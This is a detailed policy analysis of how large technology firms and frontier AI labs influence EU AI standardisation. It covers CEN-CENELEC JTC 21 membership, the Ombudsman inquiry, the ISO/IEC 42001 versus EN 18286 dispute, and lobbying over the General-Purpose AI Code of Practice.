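The anecdote about the seven hands shows a weakness in the procedure, although it does not identify the company or the standard, and nobody can say how often such things happen. To judge consensus, a convenor has to know which interests are in the room, but participants in JTC 21 meetings hear only a person's name and country. A convenor who does not know where the seven people work will mistake one company's support for the support of seven countries. Requiring people to state their employer before they speak would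 largely solve this without excluding anyone.

Another anonymous expert reported being the only European in the room at some meetings. Most company representatives in the sample work for European firms, so the explanation may well be that many of them rarely attend. An officer of one national AI committee said that about twenty people followed its work and at most five wrote standards. If that is typical, a firm with four full-time specialists has much more influence than its share of the names suggests.

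### The French, British and Dutch lists

A few national bodies publish membership lists for their mirror committees. Corporate Europe Observatory analysed three of these lists as they stood around the end of 2024.

| Mirror committee | Members listed | Industry | Academics | Civil society | Large technology firms named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (AFNOR) | Not stated | More than half | 18% | 4% | Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM |
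| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people (2%) | Amazon, Google, Huawei, IBM, Microsoft, Meta |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people (58%) | Not stated | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches | None |

Britain still takes part in European standardisation despite having left the EU. About a quarter of its committee, or some 22 people, came from large corporations or multinationals. That category covers every sector, so Big Tech's share must be smaller. The Dutch list suggests that a domestic company can also dominate a national committee. Philips, a Dutch maker of medical equipment, has more branches on the Dutch committee than there are civil society organisations.

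These lists are better evidence than LinkedIn profiles because the national bodies published them. They support two of the critics' points. The same few American and Chinese firms appear in both the French and British committees, as one would expect from the account of multi-country membership. Civil society's share is even smaller in the national committees, which decide the votes, than the 9 per cent it has in the JTC 21 sample.

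No stand-alone lab is among the firms the study names from these lists. Google, Microsoft and Meta are all on the British list, so frontier labs are present if labs within larger companies count. The lists are about two years old and predate Google DeepMind's statement in February 2026 that standards had become a top priority, so they cannot show whether any lab has joined since.

JTC 21 takes its experts from European national bodies. American labs might be expected to join INCITS/AI, the US mirror committee for SC 42, first, but membership there would not get them into JTC 21. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin and London, so they could apply to the Irish and British bodies in the same way as Microsoft.

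### Delegations headed by Microsoft employees

Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three of the national delegations to JTC 21, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. One of these was Ireland's, headed by a Microsoft national standards officer. CEN-CENELEC has 34 national bodies (Euronews, 2025), so three is about 9 per cent. The share at meetings may be higher, since about 200 people from only 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 plenary, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, a European trade union body. If the three delegations were among those 22, they made up 14 per cent of the countries represented.

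Under the rules, a head of delegation must vote for the position that the mirror committee agreed, even if their employer wants something else. This is a real limit because other delegates can see the vote. If a Microsoft employee voted against the agreed Irish position, for example, other Irish delegates could report it.

The rule does less to limit the influence a head of delegation can have without breaking it. People who become heads of delegation usually have the time to follow everything, and their views carry weight while the national position is being formed. At the plenary they choose how to present that position. "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object", one JTC 21 expert said. A head can also support a text without enthusiasm, or ask a question at an awkward moment. A mirror committee cannot foresee every compromise that will come up during a four-day meeting,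 so the head sometimes has to use judgement.

Microsoft employees held at least four JTC 21 leadership posts at the end of 2024, including Marta Janczarski's editorship of the committee's work item on ISO/IEC 42001. The number of posts held by frontier labs is therefore four on the broad count and again zero on the narrow count. Both figures are minimums, since the employers of most other heads and editors are not public.

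The study also cites company support for meetings. Microsoft and NSAI, the Irish national body, co-hosted the February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The European Commission replied that the host country's national body chooses the venue and that the plenary after Dublin took place at a university in Bath. Hosting probably earns a company some goodwill, but it is much weaker evidence of influence than the three delegations.

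### The Commission's defence

In January 2025 the European Commission called the industry majority "a functional feature of standards", because standards are highly technical and need industry's input. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it added that companies are also the main users of harmonised standards and the ones that need legal certainty, so it seemed reasonable for them to take an active part.

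This is a good argument for having engineers from AI companies on the committee, since someone has to know whether a proposed test can be run and what it would cost. It is a weaker argument for having four people from the same company, or for one company heading three delegations, because the fourth expert from Microsoft is unlikely to know much that the first three don't.

The Commission's second argument is that civil society is unusually well represented. It named the consumer body ANEC, the trade union confederation ETUC, the children's rights group 5Rights, Equinet (a network of equality bodies) and Algorithm Audit as active participants. It said that experts from such organisations were "clearly more numerous than for other safety regulations". It gave no figures, but the claim is plausible. It is also a low bar, because earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as the flammability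 of toys, which gave civil society less reason to attend. The AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights.

The strongest part of the defence is that Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized firms, holds one of the committee's most influential posts, the convenorship of Working Group 2. That group is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the Act. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, which has experts in every working group, recently supplied a co-chair.

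EU law guarantees Small Business Standards, ANEC, ETUC and the environmental coalition ECOS a place in standardisation, and the EU helps pay for it. On average, ANEC gets €1.37 million a year in operating grants, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, while Small Business Standards gets €1.65 million for specific projects. The total, about €4.2 million, covers all European standardisation, from machinery to medical devices, and AI is only a small part of that.

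None of the four organisations can vote on a draft, so they depend on national bodies to approve it. They can persuade people in the working group, and the participants Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed believed they had improved the protection of fundamental rights. Money does not solve every problem either. An expert from a non-profit said it took nine months to get access to documents, and Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described collecting feedback while attending meetings as "a full-time job".

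### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The group took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, so the inquiry had to be about how well the Commission supervises them.

The group wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. That would mean publishing the experts' affiliations, making consultants name their clients, releasing minutes and working documents, and balancing the interests on the committee. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter to the Commission's president titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members with their companies or organisations, and asked for any statistics on the interests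 they represented.

She also questioned the Commission's earlier claim that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how the bodies produced them. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in James Elliott Construction (2016) that the Commission must subject this work to "detailed monitoring". In 2024 the Court confirmed that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring but not for technical content. It said that about a dozen officials had reviewed and commented on all the draft standards in February 2025, and had found problems with their level of detail, structure, scope and how they fitted together. It also said its own staff would do the final assessment. For earlier standards, it had relied on the consultancy Ernst & Young, which has people in JTC 21.

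The Commission said it held no official statistics on committee members' employers, and that the membership list on the platform did not include professional affiliations. It therefore could not say how many people from Microsoft or Google were on the committee, even though it was responsible for supervising the process.

The Commission rejected the proposed rules for three reasons:

- Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. This would exclude any company that provides AI systems, and with it much of the necessary expertise.
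- A draft standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, so the public's right of access to EU law does not yet apply to drafts, minutes or agendas.
- Releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

The first reason is a sound objection to the conflict-of-interest rule, but not to publishing experts' employers, which would not exclude anybody. The third is a reason to protect the text of a draft, since people might not buy a standard they can read for free, but it is hard to see how a list of employers would reduce sales. In its January 2025 response, the Commission had also cited personal data protection. That is a better objection to publishing names, but it would not prevent CEN and CENELEC from publishing the number of experts per company.

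The second reason raises an open legal question. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had ordered the disclosure of finished standards but had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. She asked to meet Commission officials to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

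The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to her summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, had reviewed their work meaningfully, and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

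The Ombudsman cleared the Commission of wrongdoing but supported the group's main demand, more transparency, although her suggestions are not binding. Her decision does not settle whether a few large companies dominate JTC 21, because that was not the legal question and the Commission had no figures to answer it.

### The October 2025 decision to speed up drafting

While the inquiry was under way, CEN and CENELEC changed how some of the standards would be written. The standards were originally due in August 2025, but in April of that year the two bodies told Euronews that the work would extend into 2026. The delay was partly due to the wider participation that critics had asked for. Slides on the Council of the EU's website list, among the difficulties, the large number of experts who had joined without any experience of drafting standards.

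The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met on 14–16 October 2025 and adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The main one, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), was to ask JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual Formal Vote, and paused new projects, as ETUC reported in its November newsletter.

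The news service MLex reported in *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) that several of the key people involved objected to the decision. The law firm CMS reported similar warnings in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) from committee members who feared that the measures could undermine consensus.

Normally, any expert in a working group can propose wording and argue for it until the group agrees. Under the change, a few people chosen from experts who were already active would finish the six delayed drafts. That favours organisations that can pay someone to attend every meeting, including the large technology firms and ANEC, which has experts in every working group. It also favours some of the specialists whose time the EU pays for. The effect on Big Tech's influence depends on who was chosen, and the employers of the drafting group's members are as hard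 to establish as those of the committee's other members.

Dropping the Formal Vote affects the national bodies more. They normally vote twice on a European standard, at the enquiry stage and again on the final text. Without the second vote, they cannot reject changes that the drafters make in response to comments from the first. Organisations without a vote also lose the period between the two votes, which they could use to persuade a national body to change its mind.

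The decision can still be defended, because without harmonised standards each company has to work out for itself how to comply with the Act, which is easier for a firm with a large legal department. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees also suspected that Big Tech was deliberately delaying JTC 21 so that the work would stay at ISO. If they were right, a firm deadline works against those companies. At the plenary in Copenhagen a month later, the Commission again stressed that the standards were urgent, according to ETUC's account in CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

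The measures have not fully met their target. The Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026, but the draft on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment only that month (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). That draft will help determine how companies test high-risk systems for bias and what counts as fair under Article 10 of the Act. If the shortened procedure applies to it, the national bodies will vote on it only once, in the current enquiry.

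## ISO/IEC 42001: did holding the pen decide the European standard?

A list of leadership posts can show who could influence a standard, but not whether they got what they wanted. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 offers a rough test of that, because a Microsoft employee edited the international text, large technology firms reportedly pressed Europe to adopt it, and a draft of what JTC 21 wrote instead is public.

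### What 42001 and the AI Act require

ISO and IEC published 42001 in December 2023 for organisations that build, supply or use AI. Top management must set a policy and objectives and provide the resources to meet them. The organisation must assess its risks, review how well its procedures work and correct failures. An annex adds controls, such as a way for staff to report concerns, and an organisation can leave a control out if it records why. An auditor who issues a certificate has checked that these arrangements exist and that people follow them, which is different from checking that a particular product is safe.

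Article 17 of the AI Act also requires a management system, but only from providers of high-risk AI systems, and its purpose is to make those systems comply with the law. The provider needs a compliance strategy, procedures for designing and testing each system, and a plan for monitoring it after sale, and must report serious incidents to the authorities. 42001 sets no deadlines for such reports, but CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the European draft, gives providers two days for a serious incident involving critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for any other serious incident.

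### Two meanings of risk

ISO/IEC 42001 takes its definition of risk, the "effect of uncertainty", from ISO's common template for management standards. The effect may be welcome or unwelcome, and an organisation judges it against its own objectives. The European draft follows the AI Act and defines risk in terms of harm.

| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act and the European draft |
|---|---|---|
| What is a risk? | An effect of uncertainty, good or bad | The probability of harm combined with its severity |
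| Who or what is at risk? | Mainly the organisation and its objectives | People's health, safety and fundamental rights, along with property and the environment |
| Can a business opportunity count in the balance? | Yes | It has no place in the definition |

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its tests show that the software wrongly rejects many qualified deaf applicants. Fixing the fault would cost €2 million, and the company expects that leaving it alone would cost €200,000 in complaints, fines and lost customers. If the company considers only its own objectives, leaving the fault alone is the cheaper choice.

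Under the European definition, the size of the risk depends on how many applicants lose a chance of a job, whether anyone can put that right later, and whether the people affected are disproportionately at risk. Neither sum affects it. The two definitions can also differ in the other direction, since a fault that makes the software too slow to sell is a serious risk to the company but no risk to applicants.

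The difference is smaller in practice, because 42001 also requires an assessment of how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. A certified company would probably have to write down the harm to deaf applicants, but it would still be freer than under the Act to weigh that harm against its commercial aims.

### How the dispute unfolded

Proposing an ISO text for European use is normal. CEN and CENELEC have agreements with ISO and IEC that give priority to international work, provided it meets European legal and market requirements. At the end of 2023, 35 per cent of CEN's standards and 81 per cent of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international standards, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, citing a CEN-CENELEC report. A company with customers on several continents also has a legitimate reason to prefer one management system to two.

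The only evidence that Marta Janczarski, the editor of 42001, worked for Microsoft comes from Corporate Europe Observatory. It dates from a year after the standard was published, so it does not show who employed her while the committee was writing the standard. Corporate Europe Observatory also described her as JTC 21's editor "on this item", but did not make clear whether the item was the proposed adoption of 42001 or the project that became prEN 18286.

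The account of who wanted 42001 to be the quality management standard for the AI Act comes from one anonymous expert, who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 and described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech". The expert did not name Microsoft or any other company.

Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told the group that 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes while the Act deals with products, and that the two "do not fit together very well". In January 2025 the European Commission wrote that 42001 "does not align with the AI Act". It gave the example of risk, which ISO defined as risk to the organisation and the Act defines as risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had concluded in 2023 that international AI standards in general departed from the Act on important points.

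The same anonymous expert said that ISO's definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights", and that nobody in SC 42 had challenged it until the question came up in Europe. If so, the two committees' different purposes may have mattered more than their different memberships. People who had accepted the definition for a voluntary standard objected when it was going to be used to help decide whether a product was legal.

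According to this expert, JTC 21 eventually agreed to start its own project and go through 42001 line by line, keeping what fitted European law and changing the rest. Corporate Europe Observatory put the resulting delay at more than a year but gave no dates or source for the figure. The interviewees who suspected that the delay was deliberate offered no evidence, and a sincere disagreement about a definition can also take a year to settle.

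### What the European draft kept

The draft sent to national bodies in October 2025 allows a partial check on the expert's account, because it has a note at each of the five places where it knowingly reuses a passage of 42001. An annex also lists the clauses that would give a provider the presumption of conformity with the Act once the Commission cited the standard.

| Subject in the European draft | Relation to 42001 | In the list of clauses giving the presumption? |
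|---|---|---|
| Duties of top management | Modified | Yes |
| Quality policy | Modified | No |
| Quality objectives | Modified | No |
| Correcting failures to meet requirements | Partly modified, partly identical | No |
| Process for reporting concerns | Modified | No |

Only the passage on top management is in the list. The clauses that matter most legally cover topics such as design, testing, data, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The drafters' own comparison shows no counterpart in 42001 for the draft's compliance strategy or its long chapter on operating and controlling AI systems, although that chapter includes the passage on correcting failures.

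The draft also defines 55 terms without citing 42001 as the source for any of them. Eight come from the AI Act and seven, including "risk", from JTC 21's separate draft on risk management. The draft changes the meaning of "quality" too. ISO 9001, the general quality management standard that companies in every industry use, takes account of what customers expect. In the European draft, quality means compliance with the Act, a change that the law firm CMS (2025) highlighted in its summary.

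The European draft still takes five definitions, including those of "training" and "machine learning model", from SC 42's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989. Another 16 come from ISO's common template, which is also why the draft and 42001 have similar chapters, from planning and support to improvement. The draft includes one table matching its chapters to 42001 and another matching them to ISO 9001, and the two are almost identical. A reader who saw only the first table might credit the editor of 42001 with a structure that ISO uses for all its management standards.

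The notes may not mark every borrowing, and JTC 21 could have changed any of these passages before publication. But the draft fits the description of a line-by-line review and does not look like a relabelled copy of 42001.

Adam Leon Smith called the draft a "home-grown European Standard" in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. As an SC 42 convenor and editor, he had no obvious reason to play down the international committee's contribution.

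### The votes and the standard's status

The enquiry opened on 30 October 2025. The CEN-CENELEC catalogue entry shows that a second vote, on formal approval, closed on 11 June 2026. National bodies therefore appear to have voted twice, even though the emergency measures of October 2025 allowed a single vote. The entry gives no tally, so it does not show whether any delegation headed by a Microsoft employee voted against the text.

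The finished standard, EN 18286, gained its legal effect in October through a decision that Digital Policy Alert lists as Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The Commission had rejected 42001 for this purpose and accepted the text JTC 21 wrote instead.

The draft was for any organisation that provides AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's published summary describes the final version as "primarily intended" for organisations that supply high-risk systems or put them into service. The narrower focus matches Article 17, but it also gives a company selling an ordinary chatbot less reason to follow the standard.

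### How much the editor's post mattered

Critics can argue that 42001 shaped JTC 21's work before the vote. Kris Shrishak, the former participant from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, explained that a project often begins with a call for contributions, so "those who already have a policy can set the frame". 42001 had this effect on a larger scale, because JTC 21 had to examine a finished text and explain each departure from it. That work favours companies with full-time standards staff.

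The delay was harmful, but the dispute over 42001 cannot be the main reason why JTC 21's other standards are even later. The quality management standard started late and was still the first in the programme to gain legal effect.

The firms that wanted Europe to use 42001 lost on the main question, both on the definition of risk and on the focus on products, the two points their opponents had raised publicly. Corporate Europe Observatory's wording may mean that a Microsoft employee also edited the European text. If so, holding that post did not prevent the loss. An editor has to follow the group's instructions, which here seem to have gone against the international text.

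Others in the process also had influence. Small Business Standards convened the working group responsible for quality management. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer body ANEC says it contributed from the beginning. Above all, the Commission could refuse to cite the standard, and a harmonised standard without a citation would have been of little use to the companies that wanted one.

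Hennessy and Mügge argue in *European standardization in flux* (2026) that the Commission can steer standards bodies by both hard and soft means, and that doing so may damage the system's legitimacy. The dispute over 42001 is an example of soft steering. The Commission says it cannot interfere in drafting, but when an official explains that a text does not match the law, the drafters learn what will fail.

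This case is limited evidence about the influence of leadership posts. Nobody has documented what Microsoft, the editor's employer, wanted, so we cannot be certain that it was on the losing side. 42001 would probably have been the starting point whoever had edited it, because CEN and CENELEC look first to international standards. Its definition of risk came from ISO's template, which an editor could not simply have replaced. The editorship may have shaped details that no outsider has traced, but it does not explain why Europe considered 42001 or why it turned the standard down.

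Industry may still have had a subtler kind of success. The European draft requires providers to set numerical limits or other measurable criteria for their tests, but lets them choose the values. After a system changes, its risks must remain acceptable "as determined by the provider's AI risk management system". The draft only recommends consulting the people whose rights are at stake, and it makes a process for reporting concerns optional.

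*From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis that included interviews with JTC 21 experts, found that standards bodies tend to avoid hard choices about values by keeping their texts general. This tendency would produce this result without any lobbying. The Act also leaves the acceptable level of risk open, so the latitude may come from the legislators. The separate standard on risk management, still in draft, will be better evidence of whether companies keep that latitude.

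### Frontier labs as users of 42001

No frontier lab is known to have helped edit 42001, except Microsoft if it is counted as one under the broad definition, but frontier labs use the standard. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an accredited auditor had certified its AI management system, and OpenAI had a certificate by February 2026. Microsoft has one for 365 Copilot. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known stand-alone labs, have therefore accepted rules that, as far as the public lists show, other companies' employees edited.

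A certificate is weak evidence for or against a lab's influence over a standard. A lab that had no say in the standard could still certify to it because the requirements were easy to meet, or because refusing would lose it contracts.

A 42001 certificate does not give a lab the presumption of conformity that comes with EN 18286. Most of what the labs do falls outside EN 18286, because the AI Act has separate obligations for general-purpose models, but the standard can still affect them as suppliers. Under the October 2025 draft, a company that builds a hiring tool on a lab's model must check that what it buys meets its requirements and the law, and should tell the lab what it expects of the lab's quality management. Some customers may accept a 42001 certificate as part of the evidence, but others will want evidence about the model itself, which an audit of the lab's management procedures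 does not provide.

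## The EU Code of Practice: influence without a leadership post

The AI Act's main duties for frontier labs concern general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The European Commission published the detailed rules for these models on 10 July 2025 as the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Neither SC 42 nor JTC 21 wrote these rules. The safety chapter applies only to models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones.

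### Why a code came before a standard

Legislators added general-purpose AI late in the negotiations on the AI Act and left its provisions fairly vague. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the Act, explains that formal standardisation did not suit the short timetable for working out the details. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the code was due by 2 May 2025, and the duties for general-purpose AI applied from August 2025.

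The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) describes the Code in its preamble as a possible "bridge until the adoption of harmonised EU standards". The Code has less legal force than those standards because, according to the preamble, following it is not conclusive evidence that a provider complies.

If the Code was not ready by 2 August 2025, or the Commission's AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose binding "common rules" instead, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*.

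### Thirteen drafters, and separate workshops for providers

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and governance. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The selection criteria included independence and the "absence of financial interests".

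These 13 people did the work that convenors and editors do in a standards body, so frontier labs held none of the leadership posts on either the narrow or the broad count.

An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. The first draft came out in November 2024, and a survey on it drew 354 submissions. The second draft followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. About 1,000 participants could comment in writing and attend plenaries and working group meetings, but the chairs decided what went into the text.

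Companies that develop general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission listed one of these workshops among the sources of the first draft in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, a notice reposted by the website The Internet of Things. Four months later, in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the Commission promised providers further workshops and said the chairs planned to invite civil society to some as well.

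This unequal treatment has a basis in the Act. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, Article 56(3) gives model providers the leading role in drawing up a code and other groups a supporting role.

### The complaint about privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, published their joint investigation *Coded for Privileged Access* on 30 April 2025. It draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobby papers. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the organisations reportedly invited to the provider workshops. France's Mistral was also on the reported list.

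About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. The AI Office had promised to share the minutes, but the groups' sources said it never did.

In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on one another's. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or post comments. Civil society organisations got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression group, recalled officials telling them that only minor changes were still possible.

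The central charge is better documented than most complaints about JTC 21 because the Commission itself announced the provider workshops. The claim about the minutes is weaker because it rests on unnamed sources. Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true of the plenary, but being outnumbered there mattered less because model developers could also talk to the drafters in much smaller meetings.

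The two groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Microsoft had chosen the lead firm, Wavestone, to promote its Copilot assistant to French companies. Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several model providers, and the Centre for European Policy Studies had Apple, Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Summarising matters most because a point left out of a summary may never reach the chairs. The groups gave no example of a distorted summary.

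Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. They nevertheless took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

Later that month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access in the closing phase too.

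### What changed between the drafts

Access matters mainly because the text changed. The second draft is a useful baseline for those changes because Google, Microsoft and Meta all lobbied against it.

| Provision | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of systemic risks that providers must assess | Not among the four risks named for mandatory assessment | Towards the companies |
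| Training data obtained from others | Copyright checks ("due diligence") on third-party datasets | No separate measure | Towards the companies |
| Output that infringes copyright | Ban on infringing uses of the model | Safeguards against infringing output, and a ban in the terms of use | Little overall, after a weaker third draft |
| Performance indicators | Indicators to track each measure | None; providers choose and justify "appropriate" measures | Towards the companies |
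| External evaluation | A separate commitment | Mandatory, with exemptions | Little |

Discrimination is the clearest case. Google and Microsoft used identical wording in their lobby papers to ask the drafters to move it to a list of optional risks, and the third draft moved it there. Under that draft, a provider had to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

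The companies had a legal argument, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities. A small, old model can also discriminate against job applicants, so it is debatable whether that risk comes from a model being advanced. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, considered this reading too narrow. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's recitals refer to international work that treats bias and discrimination as risks of these models. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including its rapporteur Brando Benifei, also wrote to the Commission to object that the drafts were weakening the Act.

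These objections did not restore discrimination to the list. The final text names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. However, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that providers must address.

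The copyright provisions weakened in some places and tightened in others during drafting. The third draft reduced the checks on third-party datasets to a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and the final version dropped that duty. The third draft also replaced the ban on infringing uses with a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The final version is firmer on output. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary, *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, providers must put technical safeguards in place and prohibit infringing uses in their terms, and developers of open-source models must warn users about infringement.

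The performance indicators would have given regulators something concrete to check. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected to "overly prescriptive" rules in the second draft. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) omitted the indicators. The chairs had already called the indicators preliminary, so they may have had their own doubts about them.

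A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had pushed back against external evaluation and that there had been talk of removing it. The final Code kept it as a requirement, as Technology's Legal Edge reported in *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes an exemption for models that are "similarly safe" to one already assessed. That exemption could become a large gap if providers apply it generously.

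On three of the five provisions, the text moved towards what companies had asked for. Their lobbying may not have caused these changes, since the new Commission had promised to cut regulation and the US mission to the EU had sent a letter opposing the Code, as Euronews reported. The request on discrimination is the strongest evidence of company influence, because two competitors asked for the same specific change and got it in the next draft.

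### The case for giving providers more access

The Commission's defence of industry's role in JTC 21 also holds for the Code, since providers have to apply it and have technical knowledge that outsiders lack. The chairs would have been foolish to write the safety chapter without talking to them. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which the AI Office included civil society, though the Act did not require this, and gave providers direct access.

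The chairs also kept control of the drafting. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter describe themselves as independent experts appointed to lead its drafting. External evaluation stayed in the code, which suggests that they were able to resist pressure.

This defence works better for some provisions than for others. A lab's engineers can tell the chairs whether a performance indicator measures anything useful, but they have no special knowledge of whether illegal discrimination belongs on a list of systemic risks, which is a legal and political question. The need for technical advice also does not explain why the AI Office would withhold the minutes, since it could have removed trade secrets first.

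Providers also had influence that the chairs could not remove, because a voluntary code is of little use if the main companies refuse to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative thought the drafters would concede "enough to get them to sign". The Commission had some leverage because it could impose common rules, but doing so would have meant admitting that the Code had failed.

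### Who signed, and how the Commission enforces the rules

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. No major Chinese developer, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek or Huawei, is on the list.

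Meta refused to sign the code, even though it had taken part in the provider workshops and several of the rules had been softened. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro reported in *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it gave up the lighter paperwork and greater legal certainty that the European Commission offered signatories in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

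The European Commission could not penalise anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information and access to models, order a provider to reduce a risk, withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. It says it still prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the Office expected companies to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. More than 30 companies received requests, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Code has fewer signatories than that, so some of the requests must have gone to companies that had not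 signed.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents. It also summarises an open letter in which several think tanks, politicians and researchers warn that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The AI Office needs staff to check those declarations. In July it had 34 people in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, and the Commission had asked for 38 more, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

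Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help ensure that companies apply the Code consistently. Its discussions could affect what words like "appropriate" mean in practice.

### The labs' own frameworks as a source

Besides lobbying, the labs had a route into the Code through the safety frameworks that several of them had published before drafting began. In these frameworks, a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Governments and companies endorsed the general approach at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

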